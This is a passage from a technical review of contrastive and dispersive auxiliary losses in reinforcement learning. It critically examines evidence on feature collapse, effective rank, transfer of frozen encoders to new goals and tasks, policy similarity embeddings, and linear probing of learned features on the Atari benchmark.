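In the second stage, PPO trains the policy further on reward, without the dispersive loss. Policies trained with that loss in the first stage reached 87% success on the transport task, against 60% for those trained without it, and 89% against 83% on the square task. Both groups reached 100% on the two easier tasks. The reported average improvement of 26.1% across the four tasks matches the average for only the two that improved. The average over all four is about 13%. On a real robot, success on the transport task rose from 45% to 70%.

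The evidence that collapse causes the failures is much weaker. It consists mainly of plots in which the features form tight clusters without the loss and spread out with it, along with examples of failures such as colliding arms or an object released too early. The plots confirm that the loss does what it trains the network to do, but not that clustering caused the failures, which could have many causes in a policy trained on 100 demonstrations per task. A more direct test would check whether images that require different actions have closer vectors in the policy that fails.

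Spread also differs from rank. Take four vectors at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and four others at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. With $\tau = 0.5$, as in D2PPO, the dispersive loss over distinct pairs is −2.69 for the line and −2.34 for the square. The line has the lower loss although its effective rank is 1 and the square's is 2. Scaling up all the vectors by the same factor would also lower the loss without changing the effective rank.

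### Dispersive losses in one-step policies

In *MP1*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of dispersive loss in a policy that produces its actions in a single step. The policy learns only by imitation, from ten demonstrations per task, and the loss acts on several layers of the network. Removing the loss lowered the success rate on all ten tasks in their comparison.

Ten results in the same direction would be very unlikely if the loss made no difference, so the effect is probably real, though mostly small. The average gain is 4.4 percentage points, but more than half of that comes from one task, pushing an object, where success rose from 50.7% to 74.0%. The average gain on the other nine tasks is 2.3 points, and many of the individual gains are smaller than the variation between the three training runs. Sheng and colleagues describe the problem as feature collapse, but they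 infer the collapse from the training objective without measuring it.

Results are more mixed in a third paper, *DM1* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which also adds a dispersive loss to a one-step policy called MeanFlow. They report success rates 10 to 20 percentage points above plain MeanFlow on the three hardest of four tasks. But across three weights of the loss and four tasks, the dispersive version earned a higher reward than plain MeanFlow in only 5 of 12 comparisons when the policy used one step, and in 8 of 12 when it used five.

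They also tried a version of the loss that penalises correlations between entries and requires each entry to vary, which comes closest to training for high rank directly. Adding it to an older kind of policy lowered the reward in 17 of 24 comparisons, including all six on the transport task, where rewards fell from between 63 and 90 to between 0 and 23. So more dimensions are not always better. A likely reason is that training used capacity on differences between observations that the robot should have ignored.

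### Low-rank vectors and exploration

One recent result seems to point the other way. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) conclude that one contrastive agent explores well because its representations are low-rank. The agent receives no reward and always aims for the same goal. The contrastive loss alone trains its critic, as in the agent of Eysenbach and colleagues. Each state $s$ has a unit vector $\psi(s)$, and the agent moves towards states whose vectors are similar to the goal's, $\psi(g)$.

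At first all states have nearly the same vector, so every state looks like the goal. The agent visits some states without finding the goal, and the contrastive loss pushes their vectors apart. The component these vectors share doesn't help distinguish them, and because the vectors have a fixed length, it shrinks to make room for their differences. That shared component made the visited states look like the goal, so they lose their similarity to the goal as it shrinks, and the agent moves on to states it has not visited. Once the agent finds the goal, the states on the successful path become more similar to the goal again, and the agent returns by that route.

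Bastankhah and colleagues changed these vectors and confirmed that they steer the agent. When they gave a patch of one room the goal's vector, the agent kept detouring to that patch, even on trips that reached the real goal. When they gave an entire room the opposite vector, the agent avoided that room.

To test whether this requires a neural network, they replaced the network with a plain list of 16 numbers per state, and the agent still explored well on a small maze and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They then replaced the lists with a table of separate similarity scores for every pair of states. This agent needed about 100 times as many samples to find the goal, and its success rate stayed low.

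The table fails because it stores the score between each visited state and the goal as a separate number, which changes only when the goal is in the batch. Until the agent has found the goal, it therefore can't learn from failed visits where the goal is not. With vectors, any update to a state's vector also changes its similarity to the goal.

That explanation depends much more on states having vectors than on those vectors having few dimensions. "Low-rank" refers to the limit of 16 numbers per state, which the researchers set in advance. This limit is not tight, because the three-disk version of the puzzle has only 27 positions. A test of whether rank matters would compare vectors of, say, 4, 16 and 64 numbers.

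The theory even suggests that training raises the rank. The proof assumes vectors with many dimensions, all pointing in a similar direction at the start of training. By the end, the two vectors of each positive pair are identical and different pairs are at right angles, which takes as many dimensions as there are pairs. So the study doesn't conflict with the robot papers, since in both cases the contrastive loss spreads out vectors that were too similar.

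### When a lower rank is an improvement

Suppose an encoder for the maze uses three dimensions, one each for the agent's row, its column and the lamp. If the encoder drops the lamp, the effective rank falls from three to two and this does no harm. If it drops the column instead, the rank also falls to two, but the agent can no longer find its way. Effective rank therefore shows that a dimension was lost, but not whether the loss matters.

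An agent's current return only partly indicates whether its features are too compact. A collapsed encoder does no harm before the first reward, but it does harm later, when the agent needs distinctions that its features no longer contain. The agent needs some spare dimensions because its policy and value estimates keep changing during training, and also if it will have to learn a new task.

A drop in feature rank is most likely to be useful compression when it happens late in training, the task will not change, and the lost dimensions encoded things like camera position or background. It is more likely to be harmful if it happens early, if the agent has become slower to fit new targets, or if the features no longer distinguish observations that require different actions.

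None of these experiments shows a contrastive loss lowering the effective rank without reducing the return, as the compactness claim requires. The theory gives little reason to expect this, except in directions that the alterations disturb. The better-supported claim is that contrastive and related losses can discard some irrelevant variation while keeping the vectors otherwise spread out.

To distinguish compression from the loss of useful information, a study could remove the weakest directions from a trained agent's $z$ one at a time, without further training, and record the return after each removal. If the return stays the same until only five directions remain, the agent did not need the others for that task. Repeating the test with a newly trained head and a different goal would show which of those other directions the agent might still have needed.

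## Do the features transfer to new tasks?

Researchers can reuse a network trained on one task for another in several ways. Only frozen transfer, which keeps the encoder fixed and trains a new head on top of it, tests the features by themselves.

In fine-tuning, the encoder keeps learning on the new task. Good results show that the old weights were a useful starting point, but the features the agent ends up using may be new. In a test of generalisation, the agent gets no further training and has to handle a new version of its task, such as a level with a different background, with its old encoder and head. It can succeed only if its features suit the new version, but it could fail because of the head even if they do.

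Moving the goal in the maze would not test generalisation. The maze image does not show the goal, so without further training the agent would walk to the old location.

### 150 encoders and 173 goals

Wang and colleagues tested frozen transfer on a large scale in a maze. They trained agents to reach one goal and saved each encoder as soon as its agent had finished 100 episodes in a row within 100 steps each. They then trained a new head for 100,000 steps on each of the 173 goals.

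The agents differed in their auxiliary loss and in the units of the encoder's last layer. There were nine training conditions: no auxiliary loss, Augmented Temporal Contrast (ATC), and losses for

- reconstructing the image
- predicting the next vector
- predicting the discounted sum of future vectors
- predicting the reward
- predicting the agent's coordinates
- estimating values for one imaginary goal in the centre
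- estimating values for five imaginary goals, in the corners and the centre

The ordinary units were ReLUs, which keep positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. The alternative, a fuzzy tiling activation (FTA), divides the range from −2 to 2 into 20 bins and replaces each number with 20 entries. The entry for the bin containing the number is 1, the entries next to it can be slightly lower, and the rest are 0. An encoder with 32 outputs therefore produces 640 features, most of them zero. The researchers also trained encoders with 640 ReLUs to check whether size alone mattered. They ran each of 30 combinations five times, which gave 150 encoders and 25,950 encoder-goal pairs.

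The goals were ranked by how similar the best routes to them were to the best routes to the original goal. Goals close to the original generally ranked as most similar.

Without an auxiliary loss, the frozen ReLU encoders did worse on average than agents that learned from scratch. The best auxiliary loss for ReLUs, the one with five imaginary goals, raised the average above that baseline. Many ReLU encoders beat learning from scratch on dozens of the most similar goals but fell far below it on the others, almost to the level of an agent whose head received raw pixels. No auxiliary loss gave ReLU features that transferred to the dissimilar goals, not even predicting the agent's coordinates, although that loss had a weight of only 0.0001 and may have changed the encoder very little.

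Almost all the FTA encoders beat learning from scratch, with or without an auxiliary loss, and they did nearly as well on dissimilar goals as on similar ones. Changing the type of unit had a larger effect than adding any of the losses. Encoders with 640 ReLUs showed the same drop on dissimilar goals as those with 32, so the number of features does not explain the difference. ReLU encoders did better than FTA encoders on the goals most like the original.

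ATC was the only condition that used InfoNCE. The loss for predicting the next vector also had negatives, but it used a different formula and had a weight of only 0.001. ATC took its positives from three steps after the anchor and randomly shifted about one image in ten. Its encoders transferred fairly well, but not significantly better than the best of the others. ReLU agents that trained on randomly shifted images without a contrastive loss did about as well as ReLU agents with ATC. The maze results provide no evidence that the contrastive term itself improves transfer, though testing one contrastive method in one maze can't rule it out.

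All these results come from heads with two hidden layers. When the head was linear, no frozen encoder beat learning from scratch. A linear head can be too simple to use features that contain everything a new task requires. For example, if the features were exactly the agent's row and column, a linear head could only produce values that rise steadily towards one side of the maze. The true value is highest next to the goal and falls in every direction, which a head with hidden layers can represent.

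### What the encoders that transferred had in common

Wang and colleagues also measured six properties of each encoder, using 1,000 moves by a random policy. Two are sparsity and orthogonality. To define the other four, let $d_v(i,j)$ be the difference between the estimated values of observations $i$ and $j$, and let $d_z(i,j)$ be the distance between their vectors.

**Complexity reduction** is high if a fairly simple head can compute the values:

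$$1 - \frac{L}{L_{\max}}, \qquad L = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{d_v(i,j)}{d_z(i,j)}$$

$L_{\max}$ is the largest $L$ among all the encoders. If two cells have values of 0.9 and 0.5 and their vectors are 2 apart, the ratio is 0.2. If the vectors are 0.5 apart, the ratio is 0.8, and the head's output has to change four times as steeply. The measure also depends on the scale of the vectors. Doubling every entry would halve $L$, although the head could easily undo this, so comparisons between ReLU and FTA encoders need some caution.

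**Dynamics awareness** compares the average distance between successive observations, $D_{\text{next}}$, with the average distance between random ones, $D_{\text{random}}$:

$$\frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{next}}}{D_{\text{random}}}$$

If successive vectors are 1 apart on average and random pairs are 4 apart, the result is 0.75. A contrastive loss with positives from nearby time steps optimizes nearly the same quantity.

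**Diversity** is high if the encoder separates observations that have similar values:

$$1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\min\left(\frac{\tilde d_v(i,j)}{\tilde d_z(i,j)+0.01},\,1\right)$$

The tildes mean that each distance is a fraction of the largest one. Suppose the values of two cells differ by 0.1 on this scale. If their vectors are 0.8 apart, the ratio is 0.12, which adds to diversity. If they are 0.1 apart, the ratio is 0.91, a sign that the features follow the values of the old task. But the formula doesn't detect when the features merge two cells completely. Two cells with exactly the same vector also have the same estimated value, so their ratio is 0 and they count as diverse.

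**Interference** is the damage that training on some observations does to the estimates for others. Every 64 steps, the researchers computed how much the average squared prediction error on the test moves had changed, and used the worst tenth of these changes to measure interference.

The best encoders had high complexity reduction, medium to high dynamics awareness, and middling sparsity and orthogonality, but none was at an extreme on any property. Every FTA encoder had higher complexity reduction and diversity than every ReLU encoder, and among the ReLU encoders, low values of either were associated with poor transfer. Wang and colleagues think these higher values are the main reason FTA works.

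Sparsity is a less likely explanation. The sparsest encoders used ReLUs, and among ReLU encoders, sparsity had no clear relationship with transfer. These are only correlations, though, because the researchers did not change one property while holding the rest constant.

They then repeated the test on three Atari games whose cartridges contain several versions. A Rainbow agent learned the default version for 200 million frames. They then froze its convolutional layers and trained the rest of the network on the other versions, which it generally learned faster than a new agent did. In Freeway, this worked even for versions with heavier traffic and trucks instead of cars. When the frozen layers had random weights, the agent generally couldn't learn.

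Rainbow used ordinary ReLUs and no contrastive loss, so features trained on reward can transfer too, at least between versions of one game. Training lowered dynamics awareness in two of the three games, so high dynamics awareness does not seem necessary for transfer either.

### Pre-training without reward

The maze encoders all learned partly from reward. Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, used ATC to train an encoder without any gradient from reward. Although this isn't yet a test of transfer, agents using this encoder matched or beat ordinary agents in all six DeepMind Control tasks tested and in five of eight Atari games.

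To test transfer, the researchers trained one encoder for only 20,000 updates on recordings from four DeepMind Control tasks. They then froze the encoder and used it to train a separate agent on each of four other tasks, three of which involved bodies the encoder had never seen (a hopper, a pendulum and a finger that spins an object). In all four, the agents learned at least as well as agents that trained their own encoder on reward, and the gains were clearest where rewards were rare. The researchers report only learning curves, from as few as four runs each, and no table of scores, so the size of the gains is hard to estimate.

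Both groups of agents trained on randomly shifted images, so the shifts during reinforcement learning can't explain the difference. But the experiment didn't include a frozen encoder trained on reward in the same four source tasks, which might have transferred equally well.

It is also a more lenient test than the maze. Only the convolutional layers were frozen, and they output a 7 by 7 grid with 32 channels, or 1,568 numbers. The agent still learned its own compression of these to 50 numbers, as well as two hidden layers of 1,024 units. The transferred features may therefore have been fairly general visual ones, useful for any jointed body that the same simulator draws. Reward also had an indirect influence, because the recordings came from partly trained reinforcement-learning agents, and random behaviour would have shown the encoder different images.

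Atari games look much less alike, and transfer between them was weaker. When one encoder learned from all eight games, performance on three of them was worse than with an encoder trained on that game alone. Doubling the number of filters in each layer recovered part of the lost performance, so limited capacity was one cause. The researchers also trained encoders on seven games and tested them on the eighth. Performance fell in most games but stayed well above that of a frozen random encoder.

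A low contrastive loss did not reliably predict which encoders would be useful. Most ATC encoders could pick the positive out of hundreds of candidates more than 90% of the time, but Stooke and colleagues found no strong correlation between this accuracy and the agent's later performance. Randomly shifting the input images often improved the agent's performance even though it lowered the accuracy. In Breakout, a poorly performing encoder relied heavily on the paddle to tell frames apart, while a better one responded mostly to the area near the ball.

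### Matching situations by behaviour

ATC pairs observations from the same recording, so it never directly teaches the encoder that two situations in different tasks are equivalent. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a contrastive loss that does. Their policy similarity metric defines the distance between two states $x$ and $y$, which may come from different tasks, as

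$$d^*(x,y) = D\big(\pi^*(x), \pi^*(y)\big) + \gamma\, W_1(d^*)\big(P(x), P(y)\big)$$

The first term is the difference between the optimal policies' action probabilities in the two states. $P(x)$ and $P(y)$ are the distributions of the next state under those policies, and $W_1$ is the smallest average distance between matched states, measured by $d^*$ itself, over all ways of matching the two distributions. If every action has only one possible outcome, this is the distance between the two next states. The metric, which has no reward term, then adds up all future differences in behaviour, giving less weight to later ones.

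The main test is a game in which a block has to jump over an obstacle. The agent has two actions, "right" and "jump", and must jump at a precise distance from the obstacle. Suppose it should jump after three moves from one state and after five from another. The best actions differ at steps 3 and 5, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the distance between the two states is $0.99^3 + 0.99^5$, or about 1.92. Two states equally far from their obstacles have a distance of 0, even if the floor is at a different height and the obstacle is elsewhere on the screen. Pairing states by the current action alone would be far too coarse, since the best action is "right" almost everywhere.

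Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound that motivates the metric. Suppose an agent in a new task always copies the best action from the closest state in a familiar one. Its total discounted deviation from the optimal policy is then at most

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, d^*$$

where $d^*$ is the distance between its starting state and the closest match. A distance of 0 guarantees optimal behaviour. Otherwise the bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor is 199, while the deviation can never exceed 100, so the bound says something only if $d^*$ is below about 0.5. A single mismatch would have to lie at least 69 steps ahead.

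Computing the closest match also requires the optimal policy for the new task, so this is not a usable method. The encoder has to learn to recognise equivalent states from the image. The contrastive loss first turns distances into similarities between 0 and 1, $\Gamma(x,y) = e^{-d^*(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is a constant. The anchor $y$ is a state from one training task, the positive $x_+$ is the most similar state on an optimal trajectory in another, and the remaining states $x'$ on that trajectory are negatives:

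$$-\log\frac{\Gamma(x_+,y)\,e^{s(x_+,y)/\tau}}{\Gamma(x_+,y)\,e^{s(x_+,y)/\tau} + \sum_{x'}\big(1-\Gamma(x',y)\big)\,e^{s(x',y)/\tau}}$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors. The weights are the main change from InfoNCE. A negative that requires exactly the same behaviour as the anchor has $\Gamma = 1$, so its weight is zero and the loss does not push it away. With $\beta = 1$, the state at distance 1.92 would have a weight of 0.85. The researchers call the resulting vectors policy similarity embeddings (PSEs).

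The jumping game has 26 obstacle positions and 11 floor heights, which makes 286 tasks. The agents learned 18 of them by imitating optimal play, with the contrastive loss as an auxiliary loss, and then attempted the other 268 without further training. The training tasks were spread out in the "wide" grid, close together in the "narrow" grid, and chosen at random in the third. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over 100 runs. Random convolutions are an augmentation that changes the colours and textures of an image.

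| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout and weight decay | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| PSEs | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| Random convolutions | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| Random convolutions and PSEs | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

The last two rows use the same augmentation, so the difference between them comes from the auxiliary loss. This difference is large on the wide grid and smaller when the training tasks are random. On the narrow grid, the agents succeeded only on tasks close to those they had trained on, even with both methods.

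The choice of metric matters as much as the contrastive loss. Agents solved 23.1% of the wide-grid tasks when the researchers used the same contrastive loss with a distance that compares future rewards instead of actions, and 17.5% with a non-contrastive loss built on policy similarity. Random convolutions with no auxiliary loss reached 50.7%, so a contrastive loss can make transfer much worse if it pairs the wrong states. In this game, the reward-based distance matches states that are equally far from the start, even though the obstacle may be near in one and far away in the other.

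In another version of the game, the agent had to jump over red obstacles but run into green ones. Random convolutions hurt performance here because they train the network to ignore colour. PSEs without random convolutions did better than random convolutions alone.

### The need for good policies

The metric requires policies that already solve the training tasks, so the researchers computed optimal policies for the jumping game. They also tried policies that took the wrong action with a fixed probability. Generalisation stayed close to its best level until that probability exceeded 40%, and it was worse at 50%, where the policy is entirely random.

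This result is less reassuring than it looks, because errors of this kind shrink the differences between states but still leave the better action more likely everywhere. A policy that consistently preferred the wrong action in some tasks would be a harder test. The errors also affected only the metric, since the agents still imitated optimal actions.

Experiments on DeepMind Control with videos playing in the background are more realistic. The agents trained with two videos and were tested with 30 new ones. Agarwal and colleagues computed the metric from policies that DrQ had learned in 500,000 steps. On the five tasks with complete results, adding the PSE loss to a new DrQ agent raised the average score from 606 to 724, but the agent without the loss had no access to those earlier policies. When both agents started from them, the average was 662 without the loss and 726 with it, so almost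 half of the gain disappeared. The remaining gain is still good evidence that the loss helps an agent ignore the background, since both agents also trained on randomly cropped images.

### New combinations of goals and physics

A new task can also combine familiar elements in a new way. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) studied this with simulated bodies whose physics (such as friction) and goals (such as a target speed) both varied. Each test paired physics and a goal that had both appeared in training, but never together.

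The method learns separate vectors for physics and goal. For the physics encoder, positive pairs share the same physics and stage of the task but have different goals. For the goal encoder, they share the same goal and stage but have different physics. The method uses these vectors to infer a reward from expert behaviour, and an agent then learns a policy from that reward. Because the reward is what transfers, these results are only indirect evidence about the features of a policy network.

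On the new combinations, the agents reached between 93% and 97% of the expert's return in four environments. A version with a single encoder for both factors reached only 27% to 59% in the three where the researchers tested it. An older contrastive method scored between 88% and 92% without separate encoders, so they don't seem to be essential. The single-encoder version may have scored lower because it suits the rest of this design badly.

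The method also depends on a lot of outside information. The environment provides labels for the physics, the goal and the stage of the task, and the method receives 20% of the states from an expert's attempt at the new combination. With 10% of those states, the return on the running-cheetah task fell from 95% to 53%, and with none it was 4%.

Gui and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of vector were separate by training small networks to predict each factor from each kind. The physics vectors predicted the physics with 94.8% accuracy and the goal with 43.6%, against 25% by chance. The goal vectors predicted the goal with 97.1% accuracy and the physics with 34.5%, against 20% by chance. The high accuracies are expected because each encoder receives its own factor's label as an input. The lower accuracies are more informative. They are above chance, so each kind of vector still contained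 some information about the other factor.

### Which changes the features survive

*Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) offers a theory that helps explain why the results differ so much. An encoder can support a set of later tasks perfectly only if it gives different vectors to any two inputs that some task in the set treats differently. In the maze, four vectors are enough for one goal, but two goals can require up to 16, because cells can share a vector only if they call for the same move for both goals. An agent that has to estimate values for all 173 goals must tell almost every cell apart. How well an encoder transfers therefore depends on which tasks come next, so no single score can capture it.

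One set of experiments used image classifiers instead of agents, with a non-contrastive auxiliary loss that trained the encoder to preserve certain properties of each image. In one test, encoders with and without this loss all reached 100% accuracy on the original task. With only a few training examples for new tasks, the encoders with the loss scored 0.60 and those without it 0.64. On a different set of tasks, which depended on the preserved properties, the loss raised the score by 0.17. With full training data, that gain shrank to 0.02 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. An auxiliary loss can thus help or harm transfer, and its effect is largest when the new task has little data.

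An agent's contrastive features transfer most reliably to new backgrounds, provided that the positive pairs span different backgrounds. They transfer next most reliably to new layouts, as long as these lie between layouts the agent has trained on. In both cases PSEs improved on augmentation alone, although they needed good policies for the training tasks. Convolutional features also transfer to new bodies in the same simulator, but much less well to a different Atari game.

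The evidence for transfer is weakest for new goals in a familiar environment, although a loss that ignores reward should have its clearest advantage there. Features trained with ordinary units still worked when the goal moved a little but failed when it moved far, and the contrastive loss did no better than random shifts. PSEs would probably not help either, because they give similar representations to states that require the same behaviour under the old goal.

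## Can more be read out of the features?

The third claim is that features from a contrastive loss are easier to inspect. Nobody can tell where the ball is from the 50 numbers an encoder outputs, so researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts a known quantity, such as the ball's height, from those numbers. If a very simple probe succeeds, the quantity is easy to read out. Encoders trained with a contrastive loss alone do well on this test, but there is much less evidence about agents trained with both the loss and reward. Even when a probe works perfectly, the individual numbers may mean nothing on their own.

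### Linear probes and their controls

To build a linear probe, researchers freeze the encoder, record its vectors $z$ for thousands of observations together with the true value $y$ of some quantity, and fit

$$\hat y = w^{\top} z + b$$

The encoder doesn't change, so the probe can only use what is already in $z$. The usual score for a continuous quantity is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (y_n - \hat y_n)^2}{\sum_n (y_n - \bar y)^2}$$

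on observations that the probe did not train on. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, $\bar y$. If the quantity takes separate values, such as a room number, the probe is a linear classifier with one weighted sum per value.

A probe's score means little without controls. The first control is an untrained encoder, because even a convolutional network with random weights preserves a lot of information about the image. If a probe recovers an object's position with an $R^2$ of 0.90 from the trained encoder and 0.85 from the untrained one, training has added little. The second is a supervised encoder, trained directly on the true values, which gives a rough idea of the best score this architecture can reach.

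The probe also has to be simple. A large network could work out an object's position from the raw pixels, so its success would show only that the encoder had kept the information. Even a linear probe can be too powerful if the images are very simple. The agent in the maze is a single pixel, so a weighted sum of the raw pixels gives its column exactly, and a high score would not show that the encoder had helped.

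Comparing a linear probe with a small nonlinear one shows how simply the encoder represents a quantity. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) makes this comparison for two world models (networks that learn to simulate an environment) trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. The nonlinear probes had only marginally higher $R^2$, so the models represented object positions and scores approximately linearly. *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) uses two-layer networks to recover the 3D positions of a robot's gripper and a cube. Without a linear probe for comparison, such a test shows that the information is present but not how easy it is to read.

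Successive frames are nearly identical, so a probe can score well on test frames by memorising neighbouring training frames. *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* (2026) avoids this by taking its 100,000 training frames and 20,000 test frames from different episodes.

### The Atari probing benchmark

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, created a standard test of this kind. The Atari 2600 console has 128 bytes of memory, and each game keeps quantities such as the ball's position in particular bytes. The researchers used commented source code to work out what the bytes store in 22 games. This gave them 308 variables whose true values a program can read at every frame.

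They also introduced a contrastive method, Spatiotemporal DeepInfomax (ST-DIM). The anchor and the positive are successive frames, $x_t$ and $x_{t+1}$, and the negatives are other frames from the same batch of 64. Besides the final vector $\phi(x)$, the loss uses outputs from an intermediate layer, $\phi_{m,n}(x)$, each of which depends on a patch covering about a sixteenth of the screen. The first part of the loss compares the whole anchor frame with each patch of the next frame:

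$$L_{\text{GL}} = -\sum_{m,n} \log \frac{e^{\phi(x_t)^{\top} W_g\, \phi_{m,n}(x_{t+1})}}{\sum_{x^*} e^{\phi(x_t)^{\top} W_g\, \phi_{m,n}(x^*)}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the positive and the negatives. The second part replaces $\phi(x_t)$ with $\phi_{m,n}(x_t)$, so it compares each patch with the patch in the same place one frame later.

Applying the contrastive loss to patches rather than whole frames pushes the encoder to record small objects. In Pong, an encoder can often identify the right whole frame from the score and the paddles without recording the ball. But when a patch contains only the ball and empty background, the encoder has to use the ball to tell frames apart.

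The encoders trained on frames from an agent that acted at random, without a reward or a policy. Each produced 256 numbers, from which a linear classifier predicted the exact value of each variable. The score is F1, which combines the share of the classifier's predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Always guessing the most common value gives an accuracy of 0.24 but an F1 of 0.14.

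| Kind of variable | Random encoder | Frame reconstruction | Next-frame prediction | Contrastive predictive coding | ST-DIM | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of small objects | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Position of the player | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Position of other objects | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
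| Miscellaneous | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Average over games | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

The random encoder's score of 0.44 shows why the control matters. On Montezuma's Revenge, the random encoder reached 0.68, the same as ST-DIM's average over all the games. ST-DIM closes about 63% of the gap between the random and supervised encoders on average, with 88% for displays such as the score and 54% for the player's position. Training an encoder to reconstruct the frame made the variables slightly harder to read than leaving its weights random, perhaps because a ball covers so few pixels that getting it wrong hardly affects the reconstruction loss.

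The contrastive loss does not account for all of ST-DIM's lead. A version that compared only whole frames scored 0.55, below the 0.58 for predicting the next frame's pixels. Another version, which took its negatives from a different game, scored 0.26, far below an encoder with random weights. With those negatives, the encoder could find the positive just by recognising the game, which is an extreme shortcut. In Boxing, contrastive predictive coding relied on a milder shortcut, the on-screen clock. Probes of its features scored 0.79 for the clock but between 0.04 and 0.19 for the boxers' coordinates. Probes of ST-DIM's features scored 0.92 for the clock and between 0.37 and 0.56 for the coordinates.

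The supervised encoder's score is not a strict upper limit, because a supervised network can evidently fail to learn something that the images contain. ST-DIM outscored the supervised encoder on Bowling, 0.96 to 0.95. In a version of the benchmark where the agent sees only part of the state, *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games* (2023) reports a mean accuracy of about 66% for its own unsupervised method and about 38% for the supervised encoder.

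### Probes of trained agents

No agent used the ST-DIM encoders to choose actions. In an appendix, Anand and colleagues also probed agents trained with PPO on reward for 50 million frames, without a contrastive loss. On frames those agents collected, their features averaged 0.27, compared with 0.38 for random weights and 0.62 for ST-DIM. The agents' features scored lower than random weights in 20 of the 22 games.

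The low scores in two of the games may have different causes. The agent for Montezuma's Revenge never earned any reward, and its features scored 0.07, compared with 0.68 for random weights. This fits the argument that reward doesn't train an encoder to keep images distinct before the first success. The Pong agent won with the maximum score of 21, yet its features scored only 0.09. It may have encoded the ball in a way that a linear probe can't read, or kept only what it needed, such as whether the ball was above or below the paddle. The benchmark tests for exact positions, so a coarser feature gets a low score even if it is sufficient for playing the game.

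Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary. They suggest that training on reward alone often makes features harder to read, so a contrastive loss could help a lot. Testing whether it does would require probing matched agents trained with and without the loss.

CURL's appendix contains a state-prediction experiment that readers could mistake for this test. Srinivas and colleagues trained a network, without CURL's encoder, to predict the simulator's state, such as joint angles and velocities, directly from three successive frames. Its errors were low on the tasks where CURL learned as fast as an agent that receives the true state, higher on the cheetah and walker tasks, and highest on tasks such as the humanoid, where agents that learn from images had made no progress. The experiment therefore measures how hard it is to recover the state from images, not how much of the state CURL's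 features contain.

The cartpole measurement by Li and colleagues comes closer because it used jointly trained agents, but its predictor was a small network rather than a linear probe.

Some recent work probes world models instead. *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* compares frozen encoders from four methods on PushT, a task in which a pusher moves a block. It fits a linear model with a penalty on large weights to read out the pusher's position and the block's orientation, using three training runs per method. The paper concludes that its contrastive method preserves several goal-relevant variables at once. This is evidence that contrastive training can produce linearly readable features in 2026 systems, but those encoders did not have to support a policy that learns from reward.

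### When contrastive learning recovers the true variables

There is also a theoretical reason to expect linear probes to work. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves that InfoNCE can recover the variables that generated a set of images, apart from a rotation or reflection and a change of scale.

Let $u$ be a list of true variables and $x = g(u)$ the image they produce. The proof assumes that

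- different values of $u$ always produce different images
- $u$ has length 1, and all its possible directions are equally common
- a positive's variables $\tilde u$ are most likely to lie close to the anchor's, with a probability proportional to $e^{\kappa u^{\top}\tilde u}$, where $\kappa$ sets how close
- the encoder's vectors also have a fixed length and as many entries as $u$
- the encoder is flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss, with an unlimited number of negatives

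The central step follows from InfoNCE's ideal score, which compares how often a candidate occurs as a positive and as a negative. All values of $u$ are equally common among the negatives, so only the positives matter:

$$s^*(x,\tilde x) = \kappa\, u^{\top}\tilde u + \text{constant}$$

The encoder's own score is the dot product of its two vectors divided by the temperature. To match the ideal score for every pair, the vectors must have the same dot products as the true variables, apart from scale. Dot products determine all lengths and angles, so the vectors must form a rigid copy of the true variables:

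$$f(x) = c\,A\,u$$

Here $A$ is a rotation or reflection and $c$ is a constant. In a ring-shaped corridor, for example, the encoder would place the agent's positions around a circle with the right order and spacing, but the circle could start anywhere and run in either direction. A linear probe could undo this and recover the true coordinates.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the theory on ten artificial variables scrambled by a random neural network. A linear probe recovered the variables from the contrastive features with an $R^2$ of 99.4%, compared with 99.7% for a supervised encoder and 67% for the scrambled data. The $R^2$ stayed above 98% in many tests that violated the theory's assumptions about how the variables or the positives were distributed.

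However, it fell sharply once the variables' overall spread was narrower than the spread of positives around their anchors. A positive is then no more similar to its anchor than a random negative is. This could easily happen in a trained agent. Suppose an agent balances a pole so well that the angle stays within a narrow range, and the positive comes from 30 steps later. The angle at that step may be no closer to the anchor's than the angle at a random step, so the loss provides no signal for encoding the angle.

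An agent's data can break the other assumptions too:

- A single image may not show everything. Two identical frames can belong to a ball moving left and a ball moving right, and stacking several frames only partly solves this.
- In CURL, the anchor and the positive are crops of the same stored moment and have exactly the same state. The loss treats every other moment as a negative, whether its state is nearly the same or completely different, so the pairs do not tell the encoder how far apart two states should be.
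- With pairs close in time, the positives depend on the walls and the policy. If the features of the maze reflect walking distance, a linear probe might not recover the row and column.
- The reinforcement-learning loss also trains the encoder, which therefore need not reach the lowest contrastive loss.

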